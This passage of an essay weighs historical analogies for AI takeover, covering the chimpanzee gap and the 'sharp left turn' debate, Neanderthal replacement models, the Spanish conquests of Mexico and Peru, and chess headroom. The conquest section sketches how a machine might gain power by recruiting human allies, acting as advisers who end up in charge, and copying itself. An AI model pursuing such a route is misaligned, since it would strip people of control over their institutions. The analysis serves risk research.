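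In 2013, Yudkowsky set out this kind of argument and several rounds of replies to it. Humans far outnumber chimpanzees and communicate far better. The more of the difference between the species we attribute to these advantages, the less we can attribute to better brains. If the ability to accumulate knowledge is an absolute threshold that people have already crossed, nobody can gain by crossing it again.

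One reply is that people may have only just crossed the threshold of being able to share knowledge. They can talk, but they can't transfer a complete skill from one head to another or make a thousand copies of Einstein. Yudkowsky suggests that they could be 1% of the way past the threshold rather than 99%. But the first 1% may be worth more than all the rest. A thousand people who can share a little of what they know might outdo a hundred million who can share nothing, yet even if the thousand could share everything, they might still lose to a hundred million who can share a little. Printing is some evidence that later gains can be large, because the industrial revolution that followed it seems to have brought greater returns than speech or writing had.

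The other possible threshold is generality. The novelist Greg Egan imagined a theorem that any mind at the human level can think about anything thinkable, which would leave nothing further to gain. Yudkowsky finds this much less convincing than the argument from communication. Many people try to learn linear algebra and fail. If they lived long enough, they could in principle follow the instructions for simulating von Neumann with pencil and paper, but they still wouldn't understand the algebra.

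His general answer is that every gain happens only once. The steam engine could only be invented once, but that was no reason to expect inventions to stop. He accepts that hominins crossed some thresholds, but is extremely sceptical that they have crossed every important one, because humans are a young species and lack many obvious abilities.

Vinding is right that no machine can repeat the invention of language, and his argument is a good reason not to infer the size of the next gap from the size of the last one. But it doesn't show that the next gap will be too small for dominance. The European armies that conquered most of Africa in the late nineteenth century fought people who also had language and improving technology, and the Europeans' lead in technology was often enough to win. Understanding a rival in general terms also gives little protection. For example, knowing that physics limits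 how much a machine can compute doesn't let anyone predict what it will do next.

Yudkowsky's answer is also incomplete. It shows that further thresholds are possible, and perhaps likely, but it doesn't show that a machine would cross one soon after reaching human ability, or that crossing it would matter as much as acquiring language did.

### The sharp left turn

Soares (2022), in *A central AI alignment problem*, uses the comparison with apes in a prediction about safety. He expects a "sharp left turn", when AI systems start to work very well in areas far from those they trained in, including areas that let them reshape the world "in the way that humans reshape the world and chimps don't". He also expects that whatever had kept the systems' goals in line with human ones would fail at that point. Only the first prediction, of a sudden growth in ability, bears on the speed of takeoff.

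Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that human ability rose quickly for a reason that has no counterpart in AI. In most species, nearly everything an animal learns is lost when it dies. Only its genes carry information to the next generation, and they change very slowly. Culture let humans keep some of what each generation learned.

He estimates how much faster culture changes than genes. If a brain adjusts itself twice a second and a generation lasts 20 years, the brain makes about 1.2 billion adjustments for each one evolution makes. Even if only one ten-thousandth of what people learn enters the culture, culture changes about 100,000 times as fast as genes. The numbers are very rough, and an adjustment to a brain isn't the same unit as a change in a gene pool. But the difference would still be large if the estimate were a thousand times too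 high.

On Pope's account, brains improved smoothly and the results jumped because a vast amount of learning had been going to waste. AI developers waste nothing comparable. They put most of their computing power into one large training run, rather than training billions of small models, deleting them all and keeping only a slight change to the design. They usually start each new model from scratch, but each uses far more computing power than the one before. If every model used ten times as much as the last, reusing the computing power used to train all the earlier ones would add only about 11% to the newest model's total.

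Pope concludes that evolution should play no part in forecasts of AI, even as an illustration, because we know why human ability jumped and the same cause isn't present in AI. He compares evolution to a car company whose cars explode because its mad owners use landmines as hubcaps, and argues that other car makers have nothing to learn from it.

He still thinks a fast takeoff is possible by two other routes. AIs could do AI research, and progress could speed up sharply around the time they contribute more than people do. Or they could seek out new training data, for instance by running and analysing biology experiments. He expects either route to be less abrupt than the human case and easier to study in advance. A machine would also need data from each new field to master it, which limits how fast it could become good at everything.

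*Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* argues that this conclusion is too broad. Even if we fully understood one development in human history, that wouldn't be a reason to stop citing evolution as evidence for anything else. Applied consistently, Pope's standard would rule out nearly every argument from past cases, because the details always differ. This is a fair criticism of his wording, but his main point still holds because he has found an important difference between the causes in the two cases.

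His account of the past is more doubtful. Animals pass things on in many ways besides genes. Chimpanzees learn from their mothers, beavers inherit dams, and even bumblebees can learn a trick from one another that they don't work out alone. If ways around the genetic bottleneck are so common and useful, it is strange that no animal before humans made huge gains from them. Something else must have stopped other animals from accumulating knowledge, and a limit in their individual brains is an obvious candidate. In that case, the human jump did depend on a threshold in individual ability, which is closer to Yudkowsky and Soares's view.

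AI systems may also lose more of what they learn than Pope allows. A language model can work out a lot during a long task, but its internal settings usually don't change while people are using it, so most of what it worked out is lost when the task ends unless someone saves it. This happens to millions of copies every day, much as animals' learning is largely lost when they die. Developers can already have a model keep notes or train the next one on records of its work, so the loss is only partial and they may gradually reduce it. But if they found a practical and reliable way for every copy to learn from all the others, progress could speed up for much the same reason Pope gives for humans.

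### Where recent AI progress is relevant

Improvements in AI are relevant to Christiano's prediction that progress will be fairly smooth when developers select for usefulness, though they don't explain why hominins became so much more capable than chimpanzees. He expected weaker systems to transform the world before very powerful ones arrived, whereas the fast-takeoff view allows for a world that looks ordinary until shortly before then. Language models became useful to businesses and scientists while they still had obvious weaknesses, which fits Christiano's view better. But his forecast about economic growth, which would separate the two views most clearly, remains untested because the world economy is still nowhere near doubling in four years.

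Yudkowsky's argument is also mostly about the period after AIs can do most AI research themselves. Until then, people supply much of the effort, as natural selection did for brains, and he too would expect steady progress. If his argument is right, the same amount of human work and computing power should begin to produce larger improvements as AIs take over more of the research. If it doesn't, either the returns are falling or something AIs can't easily speed up, such as the supply of chips or the time experiments take, is limiting progress.

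## Neanderthals: replacement of a species with a brain as large

In a 2015 talk, Bostrom asked why the chimpanzees and the Neanderthals had not flicked humanity's off switch, as if both had lost to a cleverer rival. But a Neanderthal's brain was as large as ours, while a chimpanzee's is less than a third the size. If *Homo sapiens* replaced the Neanderthals by being slightly cleverer, a machine might need only a slight lead over people. That depends on why the Neanderthals disappeared, which researchers still dispute.

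### Brains, dates and numbers

Neanderthals lived in Europe and western Asia from at least 430,000 years ago until about 40,000 years ago. Most estimates of their average brain volume fall between 1,400 and 1,500 cm³, slightly above today's human average of 1,350 cm³. They were heavily built, so their brains were not unusually large for their bodies. Their skulls were longer and lower than ours, which suggests that their brains were organised differently, but nobody knows how this affected their thinking.

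*Homo sapiens* had reached the eastern Mediterranean by 120,000 years ago without replacing the Neanderthals. *Genetic diversity of late Neanderthals in northwestern Europe* (Bossoms Mesa, Essel and colleagues, 2026) dates the start of the two species' overlap in that region to about 47,000 years ago. The Neanderthals were gone about 7,000 years, or 280 generations, later. *Regional impacts of climate change and its relevance to human evolution* suggests that they may have lasted until 36,000 years ago in southern Iberia.

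There were never many Neanderthals. Estimates of how many were alive at once run from 5,000 to 70,000. Their *effective population size*, the size of an idealised population that would lose genetic variety by chance at the same rate, was only about 3,000 to 3,900. Estimates for *Homo sapiens* vary even more, but most are much higher.

Neanderthal numbers also seem to have fallen shortly before the species died out. *Archaeogenetic insights into the demographic history of Late Neanderthals* (Fotiadou, Pedersen and colleagues, 2026) analyzes mitochondrial DNA, which is inherited only from the mother. Of 22 late Neanderthals, 20 belonged to a single lineage that began to branch about 65,000 years ago, probably in southwestern France, after a very cold period in which most older lineages vanished. The effective population size began to drop sharply about 44,500 years ago and reached its lowest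 point about 42,000 years ago. *Homo sapiens* was already in Europe by then, but the timing doesn't show what caused the drop. Mitochondrial DNA is also a very small part of the genome.

### Interbreeding

The Neanderthals did not vanish completely, since people without recent African ancestry get about 2% of their DNA from them. In *Neandertal Ancestry through Time* (2024), Leonardo Iasi and colleagues dated most of the interbreeding to between 50,500 and 43,500 years ago.

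All 13 *Homo sapiens* genomes from Eurasia that are more than 40,000 years old contain Neanderthal DNA, and four of the 13 people had a Neanderthal ancestor only four to ten generations back. Yet Bossoms Mesa and colleagues note that none of the 16 Neanderthals from the last 50,000 years with usable nuclear DNA had a recent *Homo sapiens* ancestor. The difference may have arisen because the children of mixed couples usually grew up among *Homo sapiens*, or because interbreeding affected only a few local groups of Neanderthals.

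This is some evidence against the idea that Neanderthals disappeared by absorption. *A simple analytical model for Neanderthal disappearance due to genetic dilution* describes small groups of *Homo sapiens* repeatedly joining Neanderthal communities until little Neanderthal DNA remained. If that was the main process, some late Neanderthals should have had recent *Homo sapiens* ancestors. However, the sample includes only 16 Neanderthals, and most of the interbreeding probably happened outside northwestern Europe, where many of them lived.

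### Cognitive explanations

The archaeologist Thomas Wynn and the psychologist Frederick Coolidge think the difference between Neanderthals and *Homo sapiens* was in *working memory*, the ability to hold information in mind while using it. On their account, a Neanderthal toolmaker, like a master blacksmith, had superb skills built up over years of practice, but Neanderthals were worse at planning something new that required keeping several things in mind. They look for evidence of better working memory in things like traps, which have to work when nobody is there, and find it only late and among *Homo sapiens*. But most earlier *Homo sapiens* left no such evidence either, and they presumably had much the same brains as their descendants.

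Others suggest that a difference in language explains the replacement. Neanderthals shared the human form of FOXP2, a gene that disrupts speech when damaged, and a Neanderthal throat bone from Kebara Cave in Israel looks much like a modern one. So they could probably speak in some way. Neither fact shows whether they had full grammar, and fossils probably can't show that.

The best-known genetic proposal comes from *Human TKTL1 implies greater neurogenesis in frontal neocortex of modern humans* (Pinson, Xing and colleagues, 2022). The protein TKTL1 differs by one amino acid between Neanderthals and nearly all living people. The researchers put each version into the brains of mouse embryos. The modern version increased the number of basal radial glia, cells that produce neurons, and the Neanderthal version did not. Human brain organoids, tiny clumps of tissue grown from stem cells, produced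 fewer neurons when given the Neanderthal version. Because TKTL1 is most active in the frontal lobe, the group inferred that modern humans have more neurons there. According to MPI-CBG's *Modern humans generate more brain neurons than Neandertals*, Wieland Huttner, who supervised the work, found it "tempting to speculate" that this had improved human thinking.

However, Herai, Semendeferi and Muotri (2023) pointed out in a comment that some living people have the Neanderthal version, and disputed that the variant explains differences in the brain. Pinson, Maricic and colleagues (2023) replied that they knew about these carriers, and that the variant's effect on the adult brain was a separate question from its effect on a developing one.

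In *Evaluating the effects of archaic protein-altering variants in living human adults*, Molz, Lana Alberro and colleagues (2025) found 62 carriers of the Neanderthal version among about 455,000 people in UK Biobank, a large medical database. Five unrelated carriers had brain scans, and the size and thickness of their frontal lobes were mostly in the middle half of the normal range. Of the nine men in the education sample who had only the Neanderthal version, four had degrees. These samples are far too small to rule out a modest effect, but if this change accounted for the difference between Neanderthal and modern human minds, its effect ought to be easier to see.

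The same study also casts doubt on lists of uniquely human genes. It checked 37 other places in the genome where every living person was thought to have the modern version of a protein, and found people with the archaic version at 17 of them. A combination of many small genetic differences could still have mattered, but no one has identified it.

### Symbolic behaviour

About 176,000 years ago, somebody broke up stalagmites deep inside Bruniquel Cave in France and arranged the pieces in large rings. Only Neanderthals are known to have lived in the region at the time. Neanderthals at Krapina in Croatia collected eagle talons about 130,000 years ago, perhaps to wear. At Einhornhöhle in Germany, a Neanderthal carved a pattern of chevrons into a deer's toe bone about 51,000 years ago. In 2018 Dirk Hoffmann and colleagues reported that paintings in three Spanish caves were at least 64,000 years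 old, which would make Neanderthals the painters, but other researchers dispute the dating.

The treatment of dead Neanderthals varied. The arrangement of the bones at Spy in Belgium suggests burial, though some archaeologists doubt it. At nearby Goyet, somebody butchered and probably ate Neanderthals who were closely related to those at Spy.

*Homo sapiens* left far more art than this in Europe after the Neanderthals had gone, as well as a greater variety of tools, and population densities rose by a factor of two to ten in many places. These changes are the best archaeological argument for a cognitive difference, but Kolodny and Feldman (2017), in *A parsimonious neutral model suggests Neanderthal replacement was determined by migration*, give reasons for caution. In the eastern Mediterranean, the tools of the two species were indistinguishable in the period before the replacement. In Siberia,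 East Asia and Australia, the full set of new behaviours appeared 10,000 to 20,000 years later than in Europe. If these behaviours came from a better brain that *Homo sapiens* brought out of Africa, they should have appeared along the whole route. Kolodny and Feldman suggest that the cultural boom may have resulted from expansion and contact between the species, rather than having made the expansion possible.

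### Inbreeding and bad luck

Small populations can die out without a rival. Vaesen, Scherjon and colleagues (2019), in *Inbreeding, Allee effects and stochasticity*, simulated Neanderthal populations with software that conservationists use for endangered animals. They left out competition and based the Neanderthals' birth and death rates on those of human populations, so they assumed no difference in ability. They ran each simulation ten times, covering up to 10,000 simulated years.

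Inbreeding alone threatened only populations of about 50. *Allee effects*, the problems of living in a sparse population, were much more dangerous. People may struggle to find a partner or enough help with hunting and childcare. The model represents this as fewer women giving birth each year. A population of 1,000 died out in all ten runs once the average gap between births rose from three years to four. Vaesen and colleagues consider such a rise realistic because averages among recent hunter-gatherers range from 2.3 to 5.4 years.

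That comparison is less reassuring than it sounds because the model keeps death rates fixed. Hunter-gatherers who have a child every four years have not all died out, presumably because enough of their children survive, which the model can't account for. Nobody has measured the strength of Allee effects in Neanderthals or modern humans.

New DNA evidence counts against genetic decline. Bossoms Mesa and colleagues found no build-up of harmful mutations over time, and a woman from Goyet who lived about 45,000 years ago showed no sign of recent inbreeding. Neanderthals in the Altai mountains of Siberia did show signs of it, so inbreeding was probably a regional problem. These findings hardly affect Vaesen's main result, which depends on Allee effects. But the groups around Goyet also seem to have been well connected, which makes a shortage of partners, one cause of Allee effects, less likely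 there.

Timing is a further difficulty, because Neanderthals had been few for hundreds of thousands of years, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if they died out by chance just after *Homo sapiens* arrived. Vaesen and colleagues suggest that the newcomers settled between Neanderthal groups and cut them off from one another. In that case, *Homo sapiens* helped cause the extinction without needing any superior ability.

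### Migration without an advantage

Kolodny and Feldman's model includes competition between Neanderthals and *Homo sapiens* but gives neither species an advantage. For example, Europe might have room for 100 bands, all of them Neanderthal at first. Now and then a band dies out, and an offshoot of a randomly chosen band of either species takes over its territory. Occasionally a *Homo sapiens* band arrives from Africa and may take an empty territory.

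Most *Homo sapiens* who migrate to Europe leave no lasting descendants, but more can come from Africa if they die out. No Neanderthals would be left to replace those in Europe. If migration goes only one way, the Neanderthals are certain to disappear eventually, even if migration is rare. For a population of 5,000 in bands of 50, the model is compatible with a 12,000-year overlap if a territory changed hands at least about once in 500 years.

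Kolodny and Feldman also let Neanderthals migrate into Africa. When Africa had ten times as many bands and equal numbers migrated each way, the Neanderthals won only about 10% of the time, because a newcomer's descendants are less likely to take over a large population than a small one. In populations this small, chance can also outweigh a real advantage, so the Neanderthals could have been slightly better adapted and still lost. An advantage of 0.01% in survival and reproduction would have made almost no difference, and even a 1% advantage might have made little difference where small groups met.

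The model also predicts that *Homo sapiens* would sometimes gain ground and then lose it again. Something like this happened in Europe. The people who lived at Ranis in Germany and Zlatý kůň in Czechia about 45,000 years ago belonged to a *Homo sapiens* population that left no known living descendants. Later *Homo sapiens* replaced them too, and hardly anyone attributes that to a better kind of brain.

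Still, the model shows only that chance and migration could have been enough for modern humans to replace Neanderthals. Its starting conditions are that most migrants came out of Africa and that the population there was larger. A warmer climate could explain the larger population, but so could better technology or better brains, in which case the starting conditions would already include that advantage.

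### Competition and culture

Ecologists have a rule that two species living in exactly the same way in the same place can't coexist forever, though it can't be used to predict which one will survive. *Neanderthal Extinction by Competitive Exclusion* (Banks, d'Errico and colleagues, 2008) combined data from archaeological sites with climate simulations and found that Neanderthals and *Homo sapiens* used similar environments.

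William Gilpin, Marcus Feldman and Kenichi Aoki proposed culture as the deciding factor in *An Ecocultural Model Predicts Neanderthal Extinction through Competition with Modern Humans* (2016). In their model, a species with more culture can support more people on the same land, and a larger population can maintain more culture. Because of this feedback, a small group of newcomers that starts with a large enough cultural lead can displace a larger local population. Displacement is more likely if populations grow faster than culture changes, or if a cultural lead also directly harms the other species' chances.

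The cultural lead could come from better learning ability, but the model works equally well when the two species are equally intelligent. It would then resemble Henrich's account of Tasmania, in which the size of a community affects how much its members know. Vaesen and colleagues object that models of this kind assume that *Homo sapiens* was superior, so it is no surprise that Neanderthals go extinct in them. The objection is fair, since the two species had similar tools in the eastern Mediterranean, which leaves it unclear whether *Homo sapiens* had a large cultural lead at the start. Feldman worked on both this model and the one in which neither species has an advantage, which suggests how little the evidence rules out.

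### How a small advantage compounds

Suppose *Homo sapiens* parents raise 102 children to adulthood for every 100 that the same number of Neanderthal parents raise, and the land can feed only a fixed number of people. The ratio of *Homo sapiens* to Neanderthals then grows by 2% each generation. If *Homo sapiens* starts at 1% of the population and a generation lasts 25 years, the replacement goes like this:

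| Years | Generations | *Homo sapiens* share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1% |
| 2,500 | 100 | 7% |
| 5,000 | 200 | 35% |
| 7,500 | 300 | 79% |
| 10,000 | 400 | 97% |

The share reaches 99% after about 11,600 years. Doing so in 7,000 years would require an advantage of about 3.3%. The calculation leaves out luck, which matters most at the start, when one bad winter could kill all the newcomers.

A more detailed model in *Living on the edge* gives similarly small numbers. If the survival rate of the youngest Neanderthal children fell by 0.4%, the population died out in about 10,000 years, and a fall of less than 1.5% was enough to end it within 2,000 years. Warmer clothes, a wider diet, slightly better planning or more neighbours to call on in a bad year could each make a difference of this size.

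### Bostrom's question

Bostrom's answer was that humans plan around threats, but nothing known about the Neanderthals' disappearance suggests that *Homo sapiens* outwitted them in this way. There is no good evidence of a widespread war, and the two species were so thinly spread that *Living on the edge* treats violence between them as an explanation only for local losses. In the example above, the *Homo sapiens* share never rises by more than about half a percentage point per generation. Neanderthals would have had no way of noticing such a slow change, and no single action would have stopped it.

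The case is therefore weak evidence that intelligence was the cause. Neanderthals might well have disappeared whether *Homo sapiens* was a little cleverer, had more useful knowledge, or was simply more numerous and kept arriving. A small cognitive lead may have been enough, but anyone who uses the Neanderthals to argue that a slightly cleverer machine would replace people must first show that there was such a lead and that it mattered.

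The models are not especially comforting, though, because they suggest that a population can be replaced by one that is no cleverer, has no plan and means no harm. Replacement is faster when generations are shorter. If machines competed with people for the same land and energy, and their numbers relative to people grew by 2% a week instead of 2% every 25 years, machines would go from 1% of the combined population to 99% in about nine years.

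## The Spanish conquests of Mexico and Peru: takeover without a difference in intelligence

*Homo sapiens* may have been slightly cleverer than the Neanderthals, but Spaniards, Aztecs and Incas belonged to one species and had the same kind of brain. Yet small Spanish forces brought down the two largest empires in the Americas within a few years of landing. The conquests therefore show how large an effect the other possible causes of dominance can have without a difference in intelligence.

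The argument that the Spanish conquests are a precedent for AI comes from *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020). Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, added a third case, the Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque, who seized ports around the Indian Ocean. He concluded that a small force can occasionally take over a large region even if it has a tiny share of the world's resources, knows little about the region and is quarrelling internally. He thought its technology and cunning had to be better than its opponents', but not by much. He based the essay on Wikipedia articles and still stood by it after reading three long histories.

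| | Mexico | Peru | Indian Ocean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commander | Hernán Cortés | Francisco Pizarro | Afonso de Albuquerque |
| European force | about 500 in 1519, about 1,000 at the final siege | 168 in 1532 | usually about 1,000 |
| Local allies | 50,000–200,000 at the final siege | thousands | local forces in many battles |
| Epidemic | smallpox, from 1520 | before the Spaniards arrived | no significant role |
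| Divisions among opponents | enemies and resentful subjects of the Aztecs | civil war | rivalries between ports and states |
| Outcome | capital fell in 1521 | emperor captured in 1532, last stronghold fell in 1572 | a chain of ports |

### Mexico

Cortés landed in 1519 in defiance of the governor of Cuba, and marched inland with about 300 of his men. In September he entered the territory of Tlaxcala, a confederacy of four provinces that had held out against the Aztecs for decades. The Tlaxcalans attacked. According to HistoryNet, Spanish guns, crossbows and horses kept them from overrunning the camp, but within days 50 Spaniards were dead and most of the others wounded. The Spaniards' porters could have carried only enough ammunition for seven to twelve hours of hard fighting, so the Tlaxcalans could have defeated Cortés just by surrounding him.

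The Tlaxcalans made an alliance with Cortés instead. The Aztecs had almost encircled Tlaxcala, which was perhaps no more than two decades from defeat. The larger army usually won battles in Mexico, because the smaller one could rarely break its line. The Tlaxcalans had seen Spanish weapons break up their own ranks, and realised that a few hundred Spaniards could open a gap for thousands of Tlaxcalans to attack through. Hassig's *Xicotencatl* also describes a rivalry between Maxixcatl, who ruled one of the provinces, and the family that commanded the army. A victory over the Spaniards would have strengthened that family, so Maxixcatl had his own reason to want peace.

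Cortés reached Tenochtitlan, the Aztec capital, in November 1519 and took the emperor Moctezuma hostage. When the governor of Cuba sent a larger force to arrest him, Cortés defeated it and recruited the survivors. The Aztecs drove him out of the city in the summer of 1520, killing hundreds of Spaniards and thousands of their Tlaxcalan allies, but Tlaxcala took Cortés in again. He besieged Tenochtitlan the following May with about 1,000 Spaniards, a small fleet built for the surrounding lake, and a native army at least 50 times as large as his Spanish force. The city fell in August.

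Even during the siege, the allies fought only as long as it suited them. After the Aztecs captured 68 Spaniards on 30 June 1521, many of the allies left, and Hassig notes that nobody punished them for it.

### Peru

Pizarro arrived after an epidemic, probably smallpox, had killed the Inca emperor and his heir. Two of the emperor's other sons had then fought a civil war, and one of them, Atahualpa, had just won. In November 1532 Atahualpa went to meet the Spaniards in the town of Cajamarca with thousands of mostly unarmed attendants. The Spaniards ambushed them and seized him. His army was nearby but did not attack, probably in part because its commander-in-chief was a hostage.

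Pizarro captured Atahualpa in an afternoon and gave orders through him for months. He killed Atahualpa in 1533 and took Cuzco, the capital, with help from Incas who had lost the civil war. He then installed a puppet emperor, Manco Inca, who rebelled in 1536 and wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements but failed to retake Cuzco. Manco's successors held out in the mountains at Vilcabamba until 1572, so the conquest took the Spaniards 40 years.

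At the start, the empire's divisions gave him allies, and its government was centralised enough that taking one hostage could paralyse it. The Maya, who had many small states and no emperor to capture, were much harder to subdue, and their last independent kingdom survived until 1697.

### Disease

Some readers of Kokotajlo's essay, including Matthew Barnett, thought he had played down disease, which they saw as the main cause of the conquests. Diseases from Europe and Africa killed up to nine tenths of the people of the Americas, who had no immunity to them. In Africa, where disease mostly harmed the invaders, Europeans conquered little of the interior until the late nineteenth century.

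Kokotajlo replied that an empire that lost 90% of its people would still be vastly larger than the force attacking it. If it had outnumbered the Spaniards by 10,000 to one, it would still outnumber them by 1,000 to one. Barnett answered that power doesn't shrink in proportion to population, since a society that has lost that many people may no longer have a chain of command or be able to act as a society.

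Barnett is right about the principle, but the population had not yet fallen by 90% at the time of the conquest. That took roughly a century, and two of Mexico's worst epidemics came in 1545 and 1576. Smallpox reached central Mexico in 1520, before the siege. It killed Moctezuma's successor after a short reign, but it also killed Maxixcatl and many other Tlaxcalans, so it hurt both native armies. In Peru the epidemic probably helped the Spaniards more, because it set off the civil war.

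In *Predictions questions about conquistadors*, Kokotajlo wrote down his expectations about these causes before reading a long history of the conquests, then checked them against it. He concluded that Cortés would have had more than a 10% chance of winning without smallpox, and possibly more than 50%. One of his reasons was that Cortés had ruled Mexico for several months before the disease arrived. But the book, by William Prescott, dates from the 1840s, and recent historians doubt that Cortés ruled anything before smallpox arrived. Kirkus Reviews notes that most of the story of Moctezuma's submission comes from a letter Cortés wrote to the king of Spain.

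Disease may have mattered most after the fighting. The native population kept shrinking as more Spaniards arrived, so the Spanish became harder to drive out each year.

### Technology and experience

Spanish weapons were better than Aztec ones, but not in every way. Obsidian blades were sharper than steel, though they broke easily. A crossbow took about a minute to reload and an early musket a minute and a half, while a Tlaxcalan could shoot about six arrows a minute. Many Spaniards gave up metal armour for their opponents' quilted cotton. Based on his reading, Kokotajlo ranked horses as the most important Spanish advantage, followed by steel armour, steel weapons and guns. He thought the boats on the lake might have been essential in Mexico.

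Kokotajlo doubts that equipment was enough. He thinks that if Cortés had given all his equipment to 500 local warriors, trained them and gone home, they would probably not have taken over Mexico. He attributes the rest of the Spanish success to strategic and diplomatic skill, which came from experience. Spaniards had been conquering islands in the Atlantic and the Caribbean for decades. Pizarro couldn't read, but he talked to Cortés before setting out, whereas the Incas hadn't heard what had happened to the Aztecs. Atahualpa's decision to walk into Cajamarca looks foolish only to someone who knows what happened to Moctezuma. Here again inherited knowledge was a source of power, this time knowledge of how to overthrow a state rather than how to hunt seals.

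Something close to Kokotajlo's thought experiment did happen when Tlaxcala gained the use of Spanish weapons and then defeated the Aztecs. Tlaxcala didn't go on to rule Mexico, but neither weapons nor cunning fully explains why. Unlike Tlaxcala, the Spaniards had an empire overseas that could keep sending people.

Albuquerque's campaigns are the best evidence that a small force can succeed without an epidemic. His enemies had gunpowder, and sometimes more cannon than he did. He took Goa in 1510, Malacca in 1511 and Hormuz, for good, in 1515. But he failed to take Aden in 1513, so Kokotajlo overstates his success in saying that he had completed his plan by that year. More importantly, capturing a port is a much smaller achievement than conquering an empire. The Portuguese could hold the coast with better ships and forts, but most of the people of India, Persia and Arabia went on living under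 their own rulers. This contrast favours the critics, because Europeans with modest advantages but no epidemic to help them gained ports rather than empires.

Kokotajlo denies that he picked his cases to suit his conclusion, pointing out that the Aztec and Inca empires were the two largest in the Americas and both fell. This is a fair answer, but other expeditions failed. One of Cortés's captains, Pedro de Alvarado, led a force into the northern Inca empire in 1534, lost many of his people in the snow of the Andes, and found that another Spaniard had got there first. When asked about failures at a later talk, Kokotajlo guessed that six to a dozen parties had wandered around the Americas and starved, as Cortés and Pizarro nearly did.

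### What historians say about the few hundred conquerors

Dyck (2024), in *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography*, reviews eight recent books on the conquests and calls it misleading to ask how a few hundred Spaniards could defeat millions, because the Spaniards were only one part of the forces that won. The older account starts from that question, and some textbooks still give it. Macmillan's *The Conquest of Mexico* answers that superior weapons partly made up for the difference in numbers and that smallpox did even more.

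Matthew Restall, the best-known critic of the older account, accepts that weapons mattered. But according to SuperSummary, he thinks that treating them as the whole explanation is a modern version of the belief in European superiority. He attributes the conquest to a combination of five causes, beginning with disease. Publishers Weekly's review of his 2003 book, *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, sums up his view of the conquest as "in many respects a civil war between natives". The archaeologist David Carballo writes in *Native conquistadors* (Oxford University Press, 2021) that the fall of the Aztecs would have been impossible without native allies. HistoryNet goes further and calls it a Tlaxcalan victory for which the Spaniards took credit.

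Historians still disagree about how much each factor contributed. R. Alan Covey, who writes on Peru, gives less weight to both disease and technology than popular accounts do. Fernando Cervantes recognises the role of native allies but says the conquistadors transformed Europe's idea of the world more or less through their own agency, a claim Dyck finds hard to accept. The evidence is also lopsided because most eyewitness accounts are by Spaniards who hoped for rewards from the king and exaggerated what they had done.

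The emphasis on allies seems right for the fighting, but if Tlaxcala won the war, it is harder to explain why Spain got the empire. Carballo's explanation is that the two sides understood alliance differently. Mexican empires taxed the cities they defeated and otherwise mostly left them alone, so the Tlaxcalans had no reason to expect anything worse from a partner. Spain, however, was building an empire that controlled its subjects directly. The Tlaxcalans kept some autonomy for the rest of the century, more than most of their neighbours did, but much less than they had fought for.

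One critic of Kokotajlo argues that Cortés and Pizarro didn't really conquer these regions, since they toppled two young and unpopular empires and most people came under Spanish control only much later. Kokotajlo replies that people have lost once they no longer have a realistic chance of getting rid of the invaders, even if full control comes later and the worst consequences take a century to arrive. This distinction is useful, although Manco Inca's rebellion suggests that people in Peru still had such a chance for at least a few years after Atahualpa's capture.

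### How a small force grows

The conquests show that a group can take over without starting out stronger than everyone else combined. In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo describes takeover as a largely diplomatic process in which each victory brings allies for the next battle. A commenter on that talk adds that the final size of a conquest may therefore depend less on the conqueror's advantage than on how much there is to conquer.

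To see why, suppose a force fights opponents of its own size, always wins, loses a tenth of its members each time and recruits half of the losing side. It grows by 40% with every victory, and would go from 500 to more than 100,000 in 16 fights. If it could beat opponents twice its size at the same rates of loss and recruitment, it would need nine fights. The greater advantage makes it grow faster, but a modest one is enough. Recruitment matters more, because a force that wins every battle but recruits nobody shrinks by 10% each time.

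The calculation assumes that recruits are obedient, which the Tlaxcalans were not. Cortés could use his allies' army only as far as they were willing, and they could have destroyed him at almost any point.

### Which conditions a machine would need

A large shift of power, then, doesn't require any difference in intelligence. This makes it easier to believe the weak conclusion of the second species argument, that machines could become very powerful. It also means that superior intelligence is only one of the advantages to look for. A machine no cleverer than a person might still gain a great deal of power if it had useful technology and people who wanted its help.

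Two of the conditions would be easy to meet. Countries and companies are already rivals, so a machine wouldn't have to create divisions. It also wouldn't have to fight its way in, because people install machines that give them an edge over competitors, much as Tlaxcala used the Spaniards. Cortés needed an interpreter, Malintzin, to negotiate, but a machine that had learned from human writing could bargain in any major language.

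A machine without a reliable supply of robots would need human allies even more than Cortés needed native ones, to guard buildings, run power stations and carry out its plans. Kokotajlo imagines a war between people with AI advisers and people without them, after which the advisers turn out to be in charge. The machine's human allies could leave, as the Aztecs' enemies sometimes left Cortés. To stay in control after the war, the machine would also need something like the stream of new settlers from Spain, which it could perhaps get by copying itself if it had enough computers.

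*Cortes AI risk and the dynamics of competing conquerors* points out that Cortés attacked early to get there before other Spaniards did. A group of AIs that feared rival AIs might likewise act before it was strong enough to be sure of winning, and people could then defeat it. The Aztecs came close to defeating Cortés, but a victory would have done them little good in the long run if a larger expedition had followed.

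A machine would at first lack one advantage the Spaniards had, a base that their opponents couldn't reach. No Aztec army could sail to Cuba, but people could enter the buildings that held the machine's computers and switch them off. A much more intelligent machine might also have an advantage the Spaniards lacked. The Incas could learn from the Spaniards because they had the same kind of brain, and by the time of the later wars they were capturing horses and forcing Spanish prisoners to make gunpowder. People who captured the machine's equipment might still be unable to work out how to use it.

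## Chess: how much room there is above human ability

The Spanish conquests can't show how much a large lead in intelligence helps, because neither side had one. Machines can have such a lead over people only if there is enough *headroom*, meaning that it is possible to be much better than the best humans. In chess, we can measure headroom using players' numerical ratings, and a program beat the world champion in a match as early as 1997.

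### Yudkowsky's scale

In lectures, Yudkowsky draws a line to represent intelligence. Read the Sequences' *My Childhood Role Model*, an essay from 2008, places a mouse, a chimpanzee, a "village idiot" and Einstein near the left end of the line, which continues far to the right. Yudkowsky puts the village idiot and Einstein very close together because their brains have the same parts and almost the same design. When he showed the diagram at a conference in 2006, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter objected that Einstein should be far to the right, where Yudkowsky would put a computer the size of a planet.

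He admits that this picture comes partly from science fiction, which isn't evidence. His better argument is that human brains evolved for things like hunting deer and arguing over the meat, so we shouldn't expect them to be close to the best possible brains for physics. People need all their concentration to multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads.

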